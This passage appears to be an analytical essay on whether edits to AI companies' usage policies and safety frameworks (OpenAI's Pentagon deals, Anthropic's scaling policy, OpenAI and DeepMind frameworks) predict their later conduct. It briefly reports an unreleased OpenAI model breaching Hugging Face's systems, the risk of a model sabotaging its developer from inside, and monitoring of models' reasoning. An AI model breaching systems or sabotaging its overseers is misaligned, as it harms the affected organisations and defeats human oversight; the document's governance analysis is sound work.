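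Three days after the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. Amodei had used surveillance through purchased data as his example of what current law allows. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. These changes are substantial, but they concern one customer's contract. OpenAI's usage policy did not incorporate the company's national security principles until its October 2026 revision.

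Even people who obtain the contracts can struggle to establish what the parties agreed to. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause calling for "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document released through the lawsuit. A separate document, signed on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had accepted that version. OpenAI replied that the contract document was an early draft and that it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. Until the government produces a text that both sides accept as final, a forecaster should treat the clause as evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, not of what OpenAI agreed to.

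### How much warning the edits gave

| Edit | Conduct | Timing | Did the old text prohibit the conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deletes "military and warfare", January 2024 | DARPA cybersecurity project, August 2023 | Lagged by 5 months | Arguably |
| Same edit | Anduril partnership, December 2024 | Led by 11 months | Yes |
| Same edit | Pentagon contract, June 2025 | Led by 17 months | Yes |
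| Anthropic's clause on government contracts, in force June 2024 | Supply to defence agencies through Palantir, November 2024 | Led by 5 months | In part |
| Meta exempts US agencies, November 2024 | Defense Llama, November 2024 | Coincident | Yes |
| Google deletes its pledge, February 2025 | Pentagon cloud contract, December 2022 | Lagged by 26 months | Google thought not |
| Same edit | Pentagon AI contract, July 2025 | Led by 5 months | Unclear |
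| OpenAI adds its national security principles, October 2026 | Classified contract, February 2026 | Lagged by 8 months | Not relevant, since the edit added limits |

OpenAI's 2024 deletion is the clearest case of an edit that came before the conduct, though it also recorded a decision the company had made. OpenAI was already working with a military agency and wanted more such work, but it had not yet signed the larger deals, so the edit gave outsiders new information. Anthropic's clause gave similar notice to anyone who understood that an exception can matter more than the prohibitions around it. Meta announced its policy change when its partners were ready to launch. Google's deletion came long after the company had returned to large Pentagon contracts, so it was a useful warning only if it preceded weapons or surveillance work, which the known contracts do not establish.

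The Pentagon's 2025 contracts allow a rough check on whether the deals would have come without the edits. Three of the four winners had already loosened a restriction. OpenAI and Google had deleted a ban, and Anthropic had given itself an exception. The fourth, xAI, won the same kind of contract without any widely reported loosening, while Meta had waived its ban and was not among the winners. Five companies are far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, but nothing in this group suggests that loosening a policy helped to predict who would get a contract. A forecaster who knew only that the Pentagon wanted AI from nearly every leading American developer by 2025 would have done about as well.

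The edits may have been more informative about when each company became willing to sell. OpenAI's blanket ban would have been awkward to keep beside a Pentagon contract, so deleting it removed an obstacle. Anthropic didn't need to delete its general bans once it could vary them by contract. Its weapons ban is still in place, so anyone who waited for its deletion before forecasting defence work would have missed that work.

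For most of the later conduct, private terms have mattered more than public ones. They determined what the Pentagon could do with Claude from 2024, they let Meta's partners start work, and they contain the limits that OpenAI now relies on for classified use. But they are of little help to forecasters because they become public so late. The Intercept published the July 2025 contracts in September 2026, and the government had blacked out much of the text.

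Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January, issued on the customer's side, was the most useful public document in the 2026 dispute. Because it applied to every AI contract, outsiders could infer that any developer with a written limit would soon have to give it up or fight for it. The memorandum came seven weeks before both Anthropic's exclusion and OpenAI's "all lawful purposes" agreement. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 went further, barring suppliers from disabling or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves. For forecasting what an AI company's next defence contract will permit, the Pentagon's purchasing rules are a better starting point than the company's usage policy.

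## Does a dropped promise predict different decisions? Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. The policy's central promise was that Anthropic would stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, but the company dropped that promise in February 2026. If weakening a policy leads a company to act less cautiously, Anthropic's decisions since February should look riskier than the ones before.

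### If-then commitments and safety levels

Anthropic built the first version of its scaling policy around if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain capability level, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. These covered misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away.

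The promise to pause follows from this logic, since a company that must have certain safeguards before it trains or releases a model has to wait until they are ready. Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the rule would push its staff to build safeguards faster and lead other companies to adopt similar rules. It had also expected the highest levels to be too hard for one company to reach alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

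The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less prescriptive tests and safeguards; full assessments every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New capability thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance |
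| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
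| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research revised again; Risk Reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication |

When Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page, on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the latest.

### When did the promise to pause weaken?

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay a release whenever its safeguards could not keep up with its models. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has listed the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but has said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

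On the plainest reading, then, the promise ended in February 2026. GovAI, which researches AI governance, gives the same date in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. So does Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, which describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a set of more flexible responses.

There is also a case for dating the change to October 2024. Anthropic announced that version 2.0 kept the commitment not to "train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, in a statement that the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduced at the time. But Anthropic loosened many of the requirements that defined this commitment. It replaced the detailed ASL-3 safeguards with general standards. A model that could copy itself and operate on its own would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, only further tests and faster preparation.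 A promise to wait for adequate safeguards constrains a company less if the company has more freedom to decide what is adequate.

Zhu's coding supports the earlier date. Of the 57 material changes that version 2.0 made to existing commitments, 47 weakened them. Anthropic disclosed its changes better than most developers did, but its account of the revision omitted 12 of the 79 material changes and described another 32 only vaguely. Someone who read only the announcement would have concluded that the core promise was intact. Version 2.0 did tighten one requirement that matters later. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, not just show that it passed a fixed set of tests.

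A third reading is that Anthropic never made an unconditional promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not back out of.

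Karnofsky is right about the escape clause, but version 3.0 still changed the policy rather than just clarifying it. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic had to stop unless it had a reason to continue, whereas now it may continue except in special circumstances. Anthropic also removed the promise before the problem meant to justify an exception had appeared. It justified the rewrite by describing a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones press on, but acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen".

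The two dates matter for different forecasts. Version 2.0 loosened how Anthropic judges its tests and safeguards, so a forecaster should have looked for less rigorous testing. Version 3.0 concerned whether Anthropic would stop at all, so any effect can be seen only when a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards aren't ready.

### Edits that followed a lapse

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it reviewed its compliance with version 1.0 and found four shortfalls, which are listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update. Some evaluations omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed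 to establish a required safety buffer, meant to ensure that a model with six times the effective computing power would still be safe.

Two of the edits in version 2.0 accommodated problems that had already occurred. Anthropic doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model. It had sensible reasons, since teams had been rushing evaluations to meet the deadline and nobody could measure the buffer with confidence. But these lagging edits are better evidence of Anthropic's past difficulties than of its future testing, and the company disclosed those difficulties itself at the same time.

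Version 2.1, from March 2025, contains a better example of a leading edit. Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It reasoned that capability thresholds don't come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it activated ASL-3 for the first time. The old rule would have required it to define the ASL-4 evaluations by then. A forecaster who noticed the edit could have predicted that an ASL-3 model was close and that Anthropic didn't want the model's launch to depend on finishing those evaluations. It's hard to know how much work the edit saved, because version 2.1 also defined new thresholds beyond ASL-3.

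### The security change before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 changed one footnote about the ASL-3 security standard, which sets out whom Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders the standard excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees with exceptional skills who are working for a government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop a skilled employee acting alone, or a less skilled one recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

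Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, eight days after the change, and applied ASL-3 to it. Under the one-month margin used for the military edits, the change counts as coincident with the release.

In the changelog, Anthropic gives a reason for each of the two threats that ASL-3 addresses. Harm from weapons would require many users to have an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than from theft. It also thought few employees were capable of theft. The danger from automated AI research was mainly that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft. A thief who published the weights would also give everyone an unguarded model, so the weapons argument depends on such thefts being rare.

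Anthropic could have made the same argument before May 2025, in version 2.0, when it clarified which attackers the standard covered. The most likely explanation for the timing is that the launch forced the company to decide whether it met its own standard. It may have found that it could not stop these insiders, or the launch may have prompted the first careful reading of the footnote. Both possibilities fit the date equally well, and Anthropic has not published an assessment of whether its security met the old wording.

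The edit was strong evidence that Anthropic would declare ASL-3 security without protection against these insiders, since it would hardly have made the change otherwise. But that forecast almost repeats the edit, and it gave only eight days' notice. The edit was little evidence of whether Anthropic would release Opus 4, because a forecaster who expected a new model that spring would have expected it with or without the footnote. The edit was mainly useful to critics, who could ask about the security gap before the launch. Anthropic made that easy by publishing a redline and its reasons.

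### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Version 3.0 was the largest rewrite in the policy's history. Zhu found 26 additions and 60 material changes to existing commitments, 56 of which loosened, removed or relocated a commitment. Anthropic explained the rewrite at length but never identified some changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

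Anthropic stopped defining AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for future models and now uses the labels only for protections it already has. For each capability threshold, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the industry. The two can differ greatly. For the threshold at which AI systems could dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4, a level defined by the research organisation RAND, so that even attackers backed by major states would be unlikely to steal the weights. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, and publish its findings.

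The pause remains only in an appendix, as commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
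| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that its risks are contained | Delay until it at least matches their safety |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither duty to delay applies in the most likely situation, where Anthropic has one close competitor and that competitor is careless. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is clear or strong enough, and expects that it often won't have enough information to tell. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances. The current text says Anthropic "would strongly consider" doing so, which is much weaker than a promise.

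Most of the additions concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the benefits justify them. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for its safeguards, which it calls "public goals" and not hard commitments. If Anthropic redacts a Risk Report on a highly capable model so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions, an outside organisation must review a nearly complete copy and publish comments.

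### The case for and against the rewrite

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, but even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so the government help Anthropic had counted on for the higher levels had not arrived. Third, one company might not be able to implement some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

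The third reason is the strongest. If a company can't meet a condition at all, promising to wait until it does means promising to stop indefinitely, and Anthropic doubts that one company stopping alone would make the world safer. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because it made the old rule more expensive to follow but still workable. Anthropic says it had dealt with uncertain cases by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and that ASL-3 had proved feasible at reasonable cost.

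GovAI has mixed views on the rewrite. It thinks companies should be honest about their constraints rather than leave in place commitments they won't follow, and it values the Roadmap and Risk Reports, though it notes that both rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. GovAI thinks whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how others respond.

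The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objects that Anthropic was breaking promises people had relied on, and concludes that it has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He writes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for each decision, but also decides what counts as a good argument. The policy's text supports this last point, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

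The critics and defenders disagree more about whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise than about the new text. If Anthropic would have kept the promise even when it was a serious burden, the rewrite removed a real constraint, but if it would have revised the promise as soon as it became a burden, the rewrite only made that public earlier. Karnofsky's point about the escape clause supports the second view, but it's an awkward defence because it implies that people were wrong to rely on the promise.

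### Did Anthropic keep the new commitments?

Mowshowitz thought the soft commitments most likely to matter were the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the approvals required from senior figures. Outsiders can check the first two.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026 and another, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in August. The August report covers models as of 15 July. A week before that date, Anthropic had changed the policy to let a report leave out developments from the 30 days before publication. If it kept to that allowance, it published the report by 14 August, ten days before the six-month deadline. This small procedural edit predicted Anthropic's conduct very well. Anthropic made the change so that it could publish a report without rushing to include the latest developments, and it did so within weeks.

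Anthropic also appears to have kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had promised to "maintain or improve". Between April and September, it paid outsiders to attack three successive generations of its classifiers, the models that screen questions and answers to block help with biological weapons. The tests show that the classifiers were still running and that Anthropic was still updating them. They don't show whether Anthropic maintained its security against theft, which outsiders can't easily observe.

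The Roadmap offers more to check because Anthropic (2026) logs each change to its goals, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and deadlines.

| Goal | First deadline | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Report on policies for keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
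| Plan for an isolated, highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then mostly met, with little work on physical security |
| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Systematic checks that Claude's training matches its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Automated attacks on its own safeguards that match or beat outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Met in October |
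| Automated investigation of cyberattacks by users | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |

This is a respectable record. In the automated attacks, for example, Anthropic's system equalled or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. However, Anthropic graded itself. It also retired one goal, a promise to check a representative sample of training data against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. It ran the check at first, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. Anthropic also tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended.

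Anthropic says it tries not to lower a goal merely because it can't meet it, but the log can't show whether it has kept to this. When Anthropic postponed the plan for an isolated research environment ten days before the deadline, it explained that it had moved people to broader security improvements. A company that was behind schedule could have written the same entry. Even a missed goal would not be evidence about whether Anthropic would pause, because the policy doesn't require it to meet the Roadmap's goals before a release.

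### The models it held back, and the ones it released

In April 2026, six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. This was one of the company's most cautious release decisions. A forecast in February that Anthropic would soon release a dangerous model to everyone would have been wrong.

But none of the thresholds in the current scaling policy concerns hacking, so Anthropic held the model back for a reason outside the policy. The decision is evidence about the company's judgement, but only weak evidence about whether the dropped promise used to constrain it.

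The restriction did not last for later models. In August the Risk Report assessed Mythos 5. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Within seven months, Anthropic went from withholding its strongest model to selling the public a safeguarded version of a later one. Better safeguards and pressure from competitors could each explain the change.

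### The threshold for automated research

The best test of version 3.0 is its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because Anthropic reached it in 2026. One way to reach it is for the overall rate of AI progress to double, with automation as a plausible cause and progress looking set to accelerate further. Doubling is demanding because it fits two years of progress into one. If models normally improved as much in a year as a ninefold increase in computing power would allow, they would have to improve as much as an 81-fold increase would allow.

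Anthropic edited this threshold twice. In April it clarified that the doubling had to be in AI progress itself and not just in researchers' productivity. In July, version 3.4 excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools kept it steady, AI is doubling the rate of progress but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic argued that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect runaway acceleration, which is what it wants the threshold to detect. The argument is reasonable, but the edit came a week before the date covered by the next Risk Report and removed one way of crossing the threshold.

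METR had access to a private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it disagreed about the threshold, which it judged the models had plausibly already crossed. Readers have limited means of settling the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed the redactions in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

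Anthropic gave its clearest warning to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces two amendments to the prospectus for the company's share offering. In the first, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that that model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so a forecaster had more reason to trust the first amendment than any wording in the scaling policy.

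Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model, but reports differ on what the company delayed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also describes a training delay. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a release. These could be two separate measures. The difference matters because a company that delays only a release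 can still use the finished model internally, which could speed up further research.

Amodei presented the step as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has taken "voluntary and unilateral actions" that it hopes to formalise over time, though he still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. At least in this case, the looser policy was not followed by looser conduct. Nine months after Anthropic stopped promising to pause, it delayed its next model, apparently without any rule requiring it to.

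The delay is weaker evidence of caution than it first looks. It lasted only six weeks, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors did not treat it as a serious loss. Anthropic also faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, and a less cautious company under the same pressure might also have delayed the release.

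### What the old policy would have caused

The effect of the rewrite is the difference between what Anthropic did in 2026 and what it would have done if it had kept version 2.2. Nobody can observe what it would have done under the old version. Anthropic's record in 2025 is a poor substitute, because the company's models were weaker then and had not reached the thresholds where the promise would have been burdensome.

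We can still make an informed guess about November. Version 2.2 called for safeguards beyond ASL-3 for AI that dramatically accelerated AI research. It also required Anthropic to show that each model was far enough below that threshold, and Anthropic called its own assessment of Mythos 5.2 uncertain. Read strictly, the old policy would have required stronger safeguards before Anthropic released that model. On this reading, the rewrite did allow a riskier release, and the later delay has made that harder to see.

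Anthropic's behaviour under the old policy suggests it would have been less strict. In February 2026, while version 2.2 was still in force, it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a lower threshold for AI research. Anthropic concluded that it had not, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Instead of stopping, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, a step it had already promised to take for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. This decision and the footnote Anthropic changed before Opus 4 make it likely that in November it would have relied on its own judgement, or edited the old policy, before accepting a long pause.

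If so, the rewrite changed Anthropic's conduct less than its critics feared, mainly because the old promise was weaker than many readers believed. But the evidence comes from only two decisions, both made when Anthropic had less to lose by stopping than it does now.

January 2027 could provide a better test. According to Johnson, Amodei has said he may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic might instead begin training a model that it expects to cross the threshold, with weaker security than it recommends for the industry. That would be the first major decision that the new text allows but the old promise would probably have forbidden.

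## Does a new permission get used? The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's rewrite allows decisions that the company has not yet faced and may never take. Many other loosened safety frameworks do the same. They more often permit a company to do something than state that it will. A forecaster who treats a permission as a plan will overestimate how much the company will do.

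A company can use a permission only if a suitable occasion arises, and it then has to decide to take it:

- P(use) = P(occasion) × P(use | occasion)

Suppose a framework lets a company relax a safeguard if a rival does so first. If there is a 20 percent chance that a rival does so within a year, and the company would follow in 30 percent of cases, the chance that the company uses the permission is 6 percent. With a plan, no outside event has to happen first, so the forecast depends mainly on whether the company tends to do what it announces.

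In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, OpenAI said it would stop tracking its models' persuasive ability under the framework and would handle the subject through other policies. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category. The 2023 version had barred the release of any model still rated "high" after safeguards, so the edit removed a category that might soon have blocked a release. But the plan lasted only about a year. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, on how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and listed harmful manipulation among the risks it covers.

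The permission concerns careless rivals and is the first entry in the table. Zhu quotes the old and new wording of most of these edits.

| Developer and date | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No such provision | OpenAI "could adjust" its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access" | OpenAI will work with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants it |
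| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold: a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Threshold: a model that "has been used" to speed it up substantially "from historical rates" |
| Meta, April 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| xAI, June 2026 | A model must be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a benchmark | xAI judges whether each risk is acceptable, with "a margin of security" |

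### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical capability if it opens a new kind of route. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It may then lower its own requirements only if it judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the other developer.

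Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out the statement in OpenAI's announcement that it "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI listed the conditions for doing so in the next sentence, but two of them are weaker than they look. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguards would be more protective. Once one dangerous model is on the market, OpenAI could argue that a second adds little risk.

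Public acknowledgement is the easiest condition for outsiders to check. OpenAI does not appear to have acknowledged any such adjustment, so it probably hasn't used the clause in the twenty months since introducing it.

However, a rival's weak safeguards can also affect OpenAI's in another way. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, assesses whether the safeguards for each release are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. This is part of the ordinary decision, so OpenAI doesn't have to announce that it has adjusted anything, although it does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases. So competition may have affected OpenAI's safeguards even though the clause is unused.

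Other companies have comparable provisions, so this one is weaker evidence about OpenAI in particular. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind contain standards that depend on competitors or on what is already available. DeepMind's provision, added in September 2025, lets the company consider how much risk a release adds relative to competitors' models. Some researchers fear that such provisions will lower standards across the industry, since each company that relaxes its safeguards lowers the baseline for the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has replied that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. If either side is right about the incentives, a forecaster should watch for a careless release by a competitor, because it would make several of these permissions usable at once.

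### What OpenAI did when a model came close to the limit

The most serious test of OpenAI's framework came in August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, only High. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some work and slowed Astra's development. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

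Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. That means the model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Slowing down falls short of that, but the duty applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI did not conclude that its model had done so until 1 September, in a post that also discussed the safeguards such a model requires. OpenAI decides when the evidence is sufficient, so the rule left it a lot of freedom over timing.

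Even so, OpenAI seems to have become more careful. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes more secure research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power, which makes it stronger evidence of caution than a written commitment alone. It is harder to know how much the framework contributed. OpenAI explained its decision by the Critical threshold, but the Hugging Face breach would have put pressure on the company even without a threshold. By December the public could use a version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

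None of this required the clause about rivals, and it's hard to see when OpenAI would need it. The company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, without first finding a careless competitor or promising to remain safer than one. California now requires it to publish a justification for a rewrite, but that condition is much easier to meet. Because a company can always rewrite its framework instead, it is unlikely to use a narrow, conditional permission even when the occasion arises.

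The 2025 framework was most useful for predicting its own rewrite. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text again before any of its models reached Critical capability. Anyone who learned in early August that Astra was close to that threshold could have forecast a revision, and OpenAI announced one within days, so in this case the conduct predicted the edit. If the new text describes safeguards that OpenAI built for Astra, it will be a lagging edit, however strict it is.

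### Outside testing, and a permission nobody announced

OpenAI's old promise of outside access covered "model releases" in general, without specifying how many testers would get access or for how long. In the new text, OpenAI commits to independent testing of a model's capabilities only if it thinks the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It has similar discretion over whether outsiders test its safeguards.

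METR still tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025, four months after the edit. But this doesn't show that the edit was harmless, because one well-tested release is weak evidence of how OpenAI will handle a release that is late or commercially urgent. The new text lets OpenAI give testers less time, or leave them out of a release altogether, without breaking its word, while releasing a model without any outside access would arguably have breached the old text. To find out whether OpenAI is using its discretion, someone would have to compare its releases one by one, recording who tested each model, which version they received and how long they had.

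OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators in May 2026, which makes the comparison harder. OpenAI says the two frameworks together set out its practices, so someone who finds a promise missing from one has to check the other. Zhu did not count the newer document when coding the 2025 revision, because it came out thirteen months after the revision and could not have replaced anything at the time.

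A footnote in the 2025 framework contains a permission that OpenAI has had far more chances to use. It covers models that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing a larger one. If the larger model was below the High threshold, the new one will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. Zhu uses this as an example of a silent weakening, since it appears in none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog.

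Developers often release smaller and cheaper versions of their models, so OpenAI has probably relied on the footnote, and nobody outside the company would have noticed. OpenAI has probably never used the clause about rivals, which drew public criticism. The footnote has become less important because it does not cover versions of a model that has crossed a High threshold, and by 2026 OpenAI was rating its leading models High for hacking.

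### Google DeepMind's moving baseline

Google DeepMind deleted the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI research. This is the most conspicuous part of the edit, but it may not matter much, because the old text gave "2x" only as an example and a smaller acceleration could already have counted as substantial. Two other changes to the same sentence of the threshold could make more difference.

DeepMind first changed the period of comparison. The old text compared progress with the years 2020 to 2024, whereas the new text's "historical rates" could include any years up to the present. Suppose the rate of AI progress is 1 in each of those five years, 1.6 in 2025 and 2026, and 2 in 2027. The 2027 rate is then double the old baseline, but only about 1.7 times the average of all seven earlier years (8.2/7, or about 1.17). If progress accelerates gradually, a baseline that includes recent years rises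 with it, and the threshold becomes harder to reach.

DeepMind also deleted the word "can". The old threshold covered a model that could be used to accelerate AI development, even if nobody had yet used it that way. Read literally, the new one covers only a model that has already been used that way, which a company can't observe until after it puts the model to work. DeepMind may well keep testing what its models can do beforehand, but the threshold no longer clearly requires it to act on the results.

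Google's first major release after the edit, Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, did not test the new wording. Google's own assessment found that the model reached none of the framework's critical capability levels. Nothing public suggests that the model could have doubled the pace of AI research either, so the old text would probably have required nothing more.

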